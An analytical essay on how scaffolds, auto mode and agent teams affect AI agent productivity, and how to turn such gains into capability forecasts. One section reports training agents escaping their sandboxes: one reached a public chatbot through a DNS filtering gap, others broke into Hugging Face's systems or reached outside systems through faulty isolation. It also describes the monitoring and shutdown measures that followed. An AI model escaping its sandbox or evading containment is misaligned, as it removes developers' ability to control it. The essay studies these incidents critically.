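Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

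The explanation is plausible, but these figures may not show individuals changing their habits. The approval data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred to work this way from the start. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

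The reasons for stopping are more useful for judging what limits agents. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions by users and 500,000 turns that Claude had ended itself. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). In 21% of cases it needed diagnostic information or test results, and in 12% it lacked credentials or access. Better tool connection could prevent some of the stops in those last two groups, which make up a third of the total. In the logout case, an agent with access to the hosting company's logs would not have to ask the developer for them. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), some of which stored notes could have provided.

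Most of Claude's other stops were for the user to decide something, such as what a vague request meant (13%) or whether to go ahead with an action (11%). An agent with perfect memory and every tool connected would still have to ask some of these questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it, though nobody checked whether it asked at the right moments.

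Outside Claude Code, Anthropic could see only individual tool calls, not the sessions they belonged to. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes detected a person where there was none. Only 0.8% of calls seemed irreversible. Nearly half of all calls came from software engineering, where people can test and undo most work, so the habits of Claude Code's users may not carry over to fields such as medicine or law.

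### The 25% figure for auto mode

Auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most permission prompts, comes closer to a test of the overhang because it changes the restrictions directly. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Part of this increase is automatic, since each permission prompt was itself an interruption. Anthropic also reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, auto-mode users ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review).

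If auto mode caused the whole difference and people worked the same hours, each pull request took 20% less of their time (1/1.25 = 0.8). That would be a substantial gain for a change that doesn't change the model. It would also mean that people had spent four fifths of their time on something other than the interruptions auto mode removed.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it made the comparison, and users chose their own mode. Suppose that heavy users submit 12 pull requests a month and light users submit six, whatever mode they use. If two thirds of auto-mode users are heavy users but only one third of other users are, the two groups average ten and eight pull requests. Auto-mode users then submit 25% more even though auto mode has no effect. Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve fewer actions by hand makes such a difference between the groups likely.

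People also choose the mode to suit the task, so comparing each person's sessions in the two modes would not solve the problem. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, who uses auto mode for all his own coding but reviews each action when Claude comments on a colleague's work. An engineer at the software company Gusto switches out of auto mode to change live infrastructure and checks every call by hand. Careful work on live systems probably produces fewer pull requests per hour in any mode.

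The comparison group isn't clear either. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. For those users, auto mode adds a check, so having fewer checks would not explain any increase in their output.

In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Team plans, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. Anthropic could get a better estimate by comparing how output changed in the two groups. The comparison would include everyone who merely accepted the default, which would remove much of the self-selection.

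In Vorwerck's best example of a long run, the Nuro engineer started an agent at 10 p.m., and by 5 a.m. it had produced three pull requests. His team gives agents such overnight jobs when a numerical score shows whether each attempt is an improvement, so the agent can correct itself without asking anyone. The logout bug has no such score unless somebody writes a test that restarts the server.

### How much the user's knowledge matters

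The results also depend on the person giving the instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to read about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. The model rated each user's expertise in the task from novice to expert. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a script has to enforce.

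The table compares sessions of the same kind, estimated value, month and subject. Verified success requires hard evidence that the user achieved the goal, such as passing tests or committed code.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
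| Failed with no code written after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, when people gain a working knowledge of the problem. Being a programmer matters less than having that knowledge. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

A weakness of the study is that the expertise and success ratings come from the same transcript. One sign of expertise is that the user corrects Claude more than Claude corrects the user, so a person may look less expert because the session went badly. Experts might also leave more evidence of success by running tests and committing their code. This extra evidence can't explain the whole success gap between more and less expert users, because the gap is about as wide for partial success, which doesn't require such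 evidence.

Users' expertise also affects how long an agent works alone. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and an expert's to about 12. After Anthropic adjusted for the type of work, the model family and other differences, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from novice to expert (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41). Most of the raw difference therefore reflects the work experts choose and other features of their sessions. The remaining difference suggests that runs can be short because the instructions give the agent too little information, and not only because users distrust the agent or the model is weak.

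People made about 70% of the planning decisions in these sessions and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Reviewing a plan may therefore be a better use of a knowledgeable person's time than approving commands. In the logout case, a developer who understands servers would tell the agent to test its fix by restarting a server, and the agent could then do much more before it needed help.

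### Prompting, waiting and reviewing

METR's developer trials used random assignment, which the records from Anthropic lack. The first trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, is now mainly of historical interest because its models are so old. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers, who listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well. A random draw determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

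Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected it to save 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, which is a reason to be cautious about customers' impressions of auto mode. Becker and colleagues measured the time spent on tasks defined in advance because other measures can mislead. The number of pull requests, for instance, can rise because people split the same work into smaller pieces, and the same could be true of the 25% figure.

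Screen recordings of 74 tasks show that developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, 4% waiting for it, and some on prompts. They were also idle somewhat more often. If a task took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, review and cleanup would account for about 11 minutes and waiting for about five. Removing both would leave about 103 minutes, so instant responses and effortless review would have eliminated most of the slowdown, but the task would still have taken slightly longer than without AI.

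Low reliability probably added to the slowdown, since developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also complained that the tools did not use unwritten knowledge about the project, and they had a great deal of it after an average of five years on the same code. Better memory might have helped, but only if someone had first written that knowledge down.

METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the new recruits, AI shortened tasks by an estimated 4%, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer.

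METR considers these estimates unreliable. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore missed many tasks where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, estimated a speedup of about 20% using deliberately high values to explore the effect of the missing tasks.

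The second trial also had trouble accounting for waiting time. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy, then struggled to say how long the first task had taken. Counting the whole wait makes the agent look slower than it is for the developer, but leaving it out ignores the effort of switching between jobs. The Nuro engineer, who often has three or four sessions open at once, would have the same difficulty. For people who work this way, the human attention each finished job needs is a better measure than elapsed time, as in the earlier 60-minute example, but neither trial was designed to measure it.

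### When weak control stops development

Problems with control delayed OpenAI's development of new models. On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address book, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the pause lasted until 1 October.

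The monitoring had worked. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says an alert went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers within another three. But OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the training was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet, and quick detection was not enough once that proved false. OpenAI also decided not to restart the affected run, so it lost more than the eleven days. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services continued as normal.

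This was the second such interruption in three months. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had halted some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. In mid-August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning runs were still on hold.

OpenAI has since made control a permanent use of its development resources. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline training environments whose boundaries the company's strongest models try to break. A separate mechanism can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports.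 Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

The eleven-day pause was about 3% of a year, so the direct delay was modest. But OpenAI could have gone on training and using the models, and it stopped because it could not yet contain them reliably. In that sense control was the limiting factor, though the pause does not show that better control would make any particular agent more capable.

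### A thousand agents without a researcher steering

In November, Anthropic described a much larger team of agents that stayed within its limits. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that 1,000 agents running an early version of that model wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, with no researcher steering them. Each agent had its own sandbox without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor separately reviewed every action.

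Anthropic had first produced such a proof in September with a slightly older model, which needed 11 days, dozens of agents and a researcher's direction. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. Moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements still need proofs, solved this problem, which shows how better shared memory can make a long task possible.

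The November team worked without Prove2Me, using an ordinary database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. A lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers. The team used a third as many output tokens as in September, and its proof was a seventh as long. This fits McAteer's view that models gradually take over the work of specialised scaffolds, although the agents still needed to store a record of their work outside their context windows.

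The experiment can't show how much the new scaffold contributed, because the model was also newer, there were many more agents, and Anthropic supplied 47 proved lemmas from the September work and a list of 60 statements to prove. Martin calls it a toy experiment. The clear chain of command probably also helped. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents worked together efficiently when they could treat one another as tools, but struggled as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy.

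The contrast with OpenAI also does not prove that Anthropic has solved containment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed its stated safeguards. But 北京商报 describes three cases in which Claude models reached outside systems during security tests because of faulty network isolation. Anthropic responded by freezing some of its training environments and pausing non-essential training.

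The proof was also unusually easy to supervise. The agents did not need the internet, so cutting it off did not hinder them, and a computer could check every step of the result. OpenAI's agent was learning to search the web, so realistic training was harder to isolate. The agent in the logout case needs a connection to live server logs, and a person still has to judge whether its fix is right.

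## Converting scaffold gains into capability forecasts

Experiments and usage records measure a scaffold's effect in percentage points, tokens, pull requests or hours, but forecasts of AI progress mostly extrapolate from training compute or model release dates. To include scaffolds, a forecaster has to convert their effect into an equivalent amount of training compute or calendar time.

### Compute-equivalent gain

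Suppose an enhanced model trained with an amount of compute C performs as well as a plain model trained with kC. The enhancement's compute-equivalent gain is then k. In an invented example, ten times as much training compute adds 10 percentage points on some benchmark, and a better search tool adds 7. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, the tool is worth

k = 10^(7/10) ≈ 5,

or about as much as a fivefold increase in training compute.

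The same 7 points would equal a much larger increase in training compute on a benchmark where compute helps less. If tenfold compute added only 2 points, k would be 10^(7/2), or about 3,200, even though the tool would be no better. A large k can therefore mean that an enhancement is very good or just that bigger models do little better at the task.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the measure and applied it to published results for five types of enhancement: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several candidate solutions, and better data for further training. The paper uses "scaffolding" only for programs that organise a model's reasoning or pass information between copies of it. Tools, prompts and methods for choosing a solution usually count as parts of the scaffold too, although some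 of those studied also need extra training, which changes the model's weights. The table gives some of the paper's estimates.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Running cost (multiple of the original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none in translation | About 0.1% | 1 |
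| Retrieving stored text similar to the current text | Over 43 on one dataset, lower on others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 |
| Chain of thought, or reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 in coding | None | About 80 |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 in mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Further training on cleaner scientific papers | About 5 on easier benchmarks, over 67 on harder ones | About 10% | 1 |
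| Training on human demonstrations and ratings | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | About 0.3% | 1 |

Davidson and colleagues conclude that most of the enhancements improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Most of these figures are lower bounds, typically because a small enhanced model had beaten a large plain one, so the gain was at least the ratio of their training compute. Later summaries give a range instead. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a web summary of the paper, gives 5 to 20 times at the top and 5 to 30 times further down. Neither range is in the paper, whose estimates run from no gain to more than a millionfold.

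Some of the highest estimates are clearly artefacts. Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to scores on a hard mathematics benchmark and estimated that combining cleaner data with majority voting improved performance as much as using 1.2 million times more compute. They call some of these figures implausibly high. The chain-of-thought estimate is probably also too high, because the largest model in the comparison had seen too little training data for its size. They found smaller gains with newer models.

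The evidence for agents is thinner still, and the only agent figure in Davidson and colleagues' summary table is the coding figure for LATS. It rests on GPT-3.5 in LATS outperforming GPT-4 with a simple prompt, and on outside estimates that GPT-4's training took about ten times as much compute. Davidson and colleagues could not calculate a gain for most agent tasks. A model without tools can't browse the web or run a program, so no increase in its training compute would make it match the agent. They suggest comparing one agent scaffold with another instead, but even that is difficult now because most developers no longer publish how much compute they use to train their best models.

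A gain may also change with the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which studies training methods, expresses the gain as a function of compute, f(C), instead of a single number. A developer with the better method needs only C/f(C) compute to match what the old method achieves with C. If f(C) rises with C, a method will seem to improve each year because researchers measure it on larger models. The same could easily happen with scaffolds, since techniques such as chain of thought usually help large models more than small ones.

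### Why gains don't simply multiply

Two fivefold improvements make a 25-fold improvement only if their effects are independent. In the invented example, suppose stored notes and a connection to server logs each add 7 points. If they prevent different failures, together they add 14 points, which is equivalent to using 10^(14/10), or about 25, times the compute. But they may prevent many of the same failures. The agent in the logout case could learn about the restarts from either its notes or the logs, and would gain little from having both. If the second improvement adds only 3 points, the two together are equivalent to using 10 times the compute.

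Improvements can also help more together than separately. For example, connecting an agent to a company's records might not help at all until the agent has a tool description that explains what the records contain.

SaferAI, an organisation that assesses risks from AI, needed an estimate of combined gains because a leaked or openly released model can keep getting more capable as people develop new enhancements for it. Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, took most of their data from Davidson and colleagues. They first reduced many of the gains to allow for tasks where an enhancement helps less. They then combined the enhancements within each type and sorted the five totals from largest to smallest, C₀ to C₄. The overall gain is

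C₀ · C₁^M · C₂^(M²) · C₃^(M³) · C₄^(M⁴),

where M, the composability constant, is between 0 and 1. If M is 1, the totals multiply in full, and if M is 0, only the largest counts. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6, a value they call arbitrary. With this constant, two fivefold gains make about 13.

The choice of M greatly affects the combined gain. Their latest totals were 169 for data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. With M at 0.6, these combine to a gain of about 45,000. The gain would be about 1,200 with M at 0.3 and 2.4 million with M at 0.8, while simple multiplication would give about 860 million. The forecast growth rate also depends on M.

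| Composability constant | Growth per year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 4-fold | About 60-fold |
| 0.6 | 10-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 0.8 | About 40-fold | About 60,000-fold |

Lifland and colleagues consider all of these constants defensible, and their main conclusion is that there is too little data for a forecast. Few papers had tested enhancements both separately and together. The best example they found was GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, whose questions each require several linked facts. The ReAct loop added 9 points, LATS added 39 and the two together added 49, so the gains did multiply on this benchmark. But this was only one case, and it surprised them because they had expected LATS to make ReAct redundant.

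The underlying measurements were also uncertain. Four papers tested GPT-4 without a scaffold on the coding benchmark used for the LATS estimate, and their results ranged from 67% to 87%. GPT-3.5 in LATS scored 86.9%, clearly higher than three of these results but only level with the fourth. Lifland and colleagues also estimate that running LATS costs about 168 times as much as a single attempt, twice the estimate in the table, and say the LATS developers agreed with this figure.

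Lifland and colleagues came to doubt that scaffold gains should be measured in compute equivalents. An agent with internet access can do things that a much larger model without it can't, which can make the measured gain meaninglessly large. No scaffold would bring GPT-2 up to GPT-4's level in competitive programming, so there is also a limit to what scaffolds can add to an old model. Lifland and colleagues recommend controlled experiments that combine enhancements on one fixed model, and forecasts of raw performance instead of compute equivalents.

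### Forecasting scores with weak and strong scaffolds

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) forecasts raw performance separately for low elicitation, where every model uses the same simple scaffold, and high elicitation, which takes the best published results in any scaffold. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

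The forecast has two steps. The first fits a straight line to the Elo ratings of the best models by release date. These ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. The second step fits an S-shaped curve from Elo rating to benchmark score, so that predicted scores level off as they approach 100%. Pimpale and colleagues tested six methods on past results for 38 models. The two-step method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, the second lowest, and needed only public data. The test periods were short, some only two months, so they are weak evidence of how well the method predicts a year ahead.

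For January 2026, the method predicted scores of 54% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the predictions were closer together, at 55% and 66%, probably because people had put less work into scaffolds for that benchmark.

Scores for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, allow a comparison between the best scaffold and a simple one on SWE-bench Verified. There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* lists the best-scaffold score, which the developer reported, and shows no higher score before April 2026. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists the simple-scaffold score, obtained with mini-SWE-agent, the minimal loop that SWE-bench uses to compare models.

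| | Forecast for January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold | 54% | 77.8% |
| Best scaffold | 87% | 80.9% |
| Difference | 33 points | 3 points |

The high-elicitation forecast was about 6 points too high, which is within the method's usual error. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 87.6% in April, three months later than forecast. The forecast also gave a score of 90% for around March 2026. Claude Mythos, released as a preview in April, scored 93.9%, according to Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified*.

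The low-elicitation forecast was 24 points too low. It also predicted that models in a simple scaffold would reach 90% in January 2028, nearly two years after models in the best scaffold. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had already reached 97.0% in mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold, by September 2026. A forecaster who expected better scaffolds to stay worth two years of model progress would have been badly wrong.

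The two simple scaffolds differ, which may explain part of the forecast error. Pimpale and colleagues stopped each run after 50 messages or two million tokens. They warned that their method left out the new reasoning models, which use more computation per answer. Developers began to train models heavily as agents, which probably raised coding scores more than chat ratings. Some models may also have seen the benchmark's public solutions in training, which would raise scores in any scaffold.

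The gap between scaffolds has not closed everywhere. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares Codex with a scaffold that offers only a command line, on a harder set of coding tasks. Codex scored 25 points higher with GPT-5 but only 4 points higher with the newer GPT-5.4. It added about 15 points for GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, bringing it within 3 points of the full GPT-5.4. A forecast that applied the average gain of about 15 points to all three models would underestimate the gain for GPT-5 and overestimate it for GPT-5.4.

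### Counting the scaffold twice

Many forecasts start from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks models complete. METR tests each model in a scaffold, and developers train newer models to work in scaffolds, so the historical trend already includes some scaffold progress. As Starace points out, forecasts based on such figures implicitly include scaffold quality. In its original study, METR spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for two models and did less tuning for the others. It treats its results as lower bounds.

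Suppose, with invented numbers, that measured time horizons grow fourfold a year, with better models contributing a 3.2-fold gain and better scaffolds a 1.25-fold gain (3.2 × 1.25 = 4). A forecaster who extends this trend and then adds 25% a year for better scaffolds counts the scaffold gain twice. The forecast then grows fivefold a year, and after three years it is 125 times the starting point instead of 64, almost twice as high as it should be.

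In the notation from the first section, P(m, s) is the performance of model m in scaffold s. METR's trend approximately follows P(m, s) as both m and s improve. To estimate what a leaked model could do in two years, a forecaster needs to keep m fixed and let s improve, which in the example gives growth of about 1.6-fold (1.25²). To estimate how much better a company's agent will get if its scaffold never changes, the forecaster should keep s fixed and let m improve, which gives about tenfold growth (3.2²). Lifland and colleagues distinguish the same three trends and say that their own measure of scaffold gains fits none of them exactly.

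Adjusting a trend for scaffolds can still be right. If a forecaster expects scaffolds to improve by 50% a year instead of the past 25%, they should multiply the trend's yearly growth factor by 1.2 (1.5/1.25). If the tests always used scaffolds that were equally far below the best available ones, the forecaster should raise every result by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. METR's own comparison suggests that this correction would be small for its tasks, since Claude Code and Codex did no better on them than METR's scaffolds.

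A subtler form of double counting occurs when a later model learns to do what a scaffold used to do. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested whether models can learn this by training plain models to match models in scaffolds. Plain models of the same size fell short, but the gap could narrow or close if the plain model was larger, wrote out longer reasoning or had a simpler scaffold to imitate. The paper also explains the gap theoretically. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a model that writes only a short chain of reasoning can't do some searches that a scaffold can do by calling the model many times.

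If commercial models learn to do what scaffolds used to do, part of this year's scaffold gain will be built into next year's models. A forecaster who adds the old gain to a new model's score then counts that part twice, even if the new model was tested without a special scaffold. This kind of learning may have contributed to progress on SWE-bench Verified, where a minimal scaffold now scores higher than the best public scaffold did in early 2025. The scores alone can't show how much of the improvement came from it and how much from other progress.

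### Old models and small budgets

A forecast can also start from the wrong baseline if the published results describe outdated models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched more than 112,000 papers and found 18,574 that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They compared the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a value of 150.

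The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the frontier, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap also grew by an estimated 4.07 points a year. A trend fitted to published papers would therefore start too low and rise too slowly.

The size of the gap is uncertain because fewer than a fifth of the papers with readable full text give a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead lowers the median gap to 3.83 points, while assuming the day of publication raises it to 14.84. Among 746 papers that give a date and a model with a known index value, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may be more careful than most, but the true gap could well be much smaller than the headline figure.

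Missing details about the scaffold make these papers even harder to use. Only 21.2% of the papers on models with a reasoning mode report whether it was on, and only 5.6% of the papers on models that can use tools report whether the model had access to any. Yet over half of all abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general.

To show how much such details could matter, Gringras and Salahshoor start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and apply nine downgrades, such as removing tools or reasoning, which reduce the score to 9.9%. They present this only as an illustration, and it has both of the problems described above. They multiply the nine effects as if they were independent, and several steps also switch to an older or different model. For instance, the step labelled as a weaker scaffold also replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the apparent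 scaffold effect comes from the change of model.

Evaluators can also underestimate a current model by stopping it too early. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, in one ReAct scaffold with compaction. Each model could submit an answer and try again until it reached a limit of between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. The table shows how much the average score rose when models could exceed the budgets that evaluators typically use.

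| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | New budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
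| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The small gains in software don't show that tokens matter less there, because the usual budgets were already large. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

These results also somewhat overstate the models' abilities. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even when the model had no way to identify it. In half of the runs, the scaffold provided feedback on whether each answer was right, which few users could do outside fields such as programming. On Humanity's Last Exam, trying again added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. The runs without feedback are therefore a better basis for forecasting everyday work.

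The effect on trends matters more than any single gain. Newer models did better mainly because they solved harder tasks more consistently, often with large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later ones generally kept improving. An evaluator who gave every model the same small budget would therefore miss more of each new model's ability and underestimate the rate of progress. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing all models over the same wide range of budgets and reporting the whole curve.

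However, larger token budgets bring back the risk of double counting. If evaluators raise the token limit each year, part of the measured progress comes from using more tokens per task, and a forecaster who adds a separate allowance for longer runs counts that part twice. The best way to use the tokens is also changing. Splitting a fixed budget among ten attempts helped newer models less than older ones on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, so a forecaster who carried over the gain measured on older models would have predicted a gain instead of a loss.

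## What forecasters predicted and how the predictions fared

Most published forecasts of AI progress give a date for some capability without saying what will produce it. A few forecasters have named scaffolds, memory or teams of agents as a cause, and by December 2026 there is enough evidence to judge some of their predictions.

### Greenblatt on very large projects

Ryan Greenblatt had argued in 2025 that inability to learn rarely limits agents. In spring 2026, he wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that the scaffolding overhang on very large tasks was somewhat larger than he had thought. A scaffolding overhang is performance that an existing model could reach with a better scaffold but doesn't yet reach in common use. He therefore expected fairly simple changes to scaffolds to make agents much more useful than the ones most people had.

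Greenblatt's evidence came partly from a scaffold he had written to coordinate agents. Claude Opus 4.5 kept skipping large parts of long assignments until he worked around this with better prompts and coordination. He then tried two software projects that he thought would take a person between 3 and 30 years, and the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One result matched or beat a large commercial program in some respects, though it had bugs and missing features. Greenblatt had spent an hour or two writing guidance, and he sometimes had to remind the agents of their priorities or tell them to keep going.

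The same set-up did much worse on an AI research problem, where the agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. Both kinds of work were easy to check. On the software projects, an agent could write tests and keep changing the program until it passed them, so a bad decision rarely ruined the job. The research problem involved improving something already well optimised. That takes good ideas, and the agents were poor at finding them and choosing which to pursue.

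Greenblatt didn't publish a controlled comparison of scaffolds. He also reports that changing the prompts and scaffold settings made surprisingly little difference, so having some coordination probably mattered more than the details.

He also does not think scaffolds explain most of what he saw. He had expected time horizons on easily checked software projects to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thinks they are about 20 times as long. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then have a horizon of 240 hours, or six working weeks, on these projects. He attributes most of the difference to the kind of task, and thinks models' performance on METR's tasks reflects real limits on their ability. In his view, scaffolds matter most when a task would fill at least a third of the context window. METR, like Liu and Han, used much smaller tasks, which could explain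 why both found so little difference between scaffolds.

Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026, agents would complete half of such software projects even when the work would take a person years or decades. He expected 90% reliability only on projects that would take a person hours or days. The November proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which 1,000 agents produced in little more than a day, is a similar success, although in mathematics rather than ordinary software. But Anthropic used a newer model as well as a larger team, so the proof is weak evidence about the overhang. Testing for the overhang would require running a model from spring 2026 in a scaffold from the end of the year.

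Greenblatt also raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He did so partly because of the overhang, but also because recent models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations and he expected a large increase in training compute. He doesn't say how much each reason contributed.

### Cotra on dividing a project among agents

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published predictions for the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast for the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance that it would be less than 15 hours. A month later, in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) on the same blog, she called her software forecasts much too conservative. METR had just estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude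 Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra now guessed that the horizon, if anyone could measure it, would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

Measuring time horizons has proved difficult, as Cotra expected. METR's lower estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours, is less than half of her January median forecast, and its upper estimate, more than 270 hours, is over ten times that forecast.

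Her argument about teams of agents is more relevant to scaffolds. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is easier to divide, and people nearly always split up a project that takes years. If long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Manager agents would divide the work and others would carry it out. With good records, no single agent would have to remember the whole project.

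The word "consistently" matters because an agent with an 80-hour time horizon finishes an 80-hour piece of work only half the time. Six months of work is about 1,000 hours, or 13 such pieces. If the pieces are independent and nobody checks them, all 13 succeed in about one project out of 8,000. With a reliable check on each piece, the team could retry the failures and would finish all 13 after an average of 26 attempts. Dividing a project therefore helps much more when the scaffold also includes good checks.

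Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people on a project benefit from a shared understanding that written records don't capture. She suggests that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself take two months. That is about 350 hours of work, far too long for an agent that can handle only 80-hour tasks. Greenblatt's runs support this doubt. His agents often lost sight of the bigger picture and made mistakes that were obvious to a person who knew little about the project. He expected large benefits from 15 minutes of human advice every day or so, though the agents weren't very good at using advice.

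The agents on the Fermat proof divided the work among themselves, but they still depended on Anthropic, which had already done much of the dividing by giving them a list of statements to prove.

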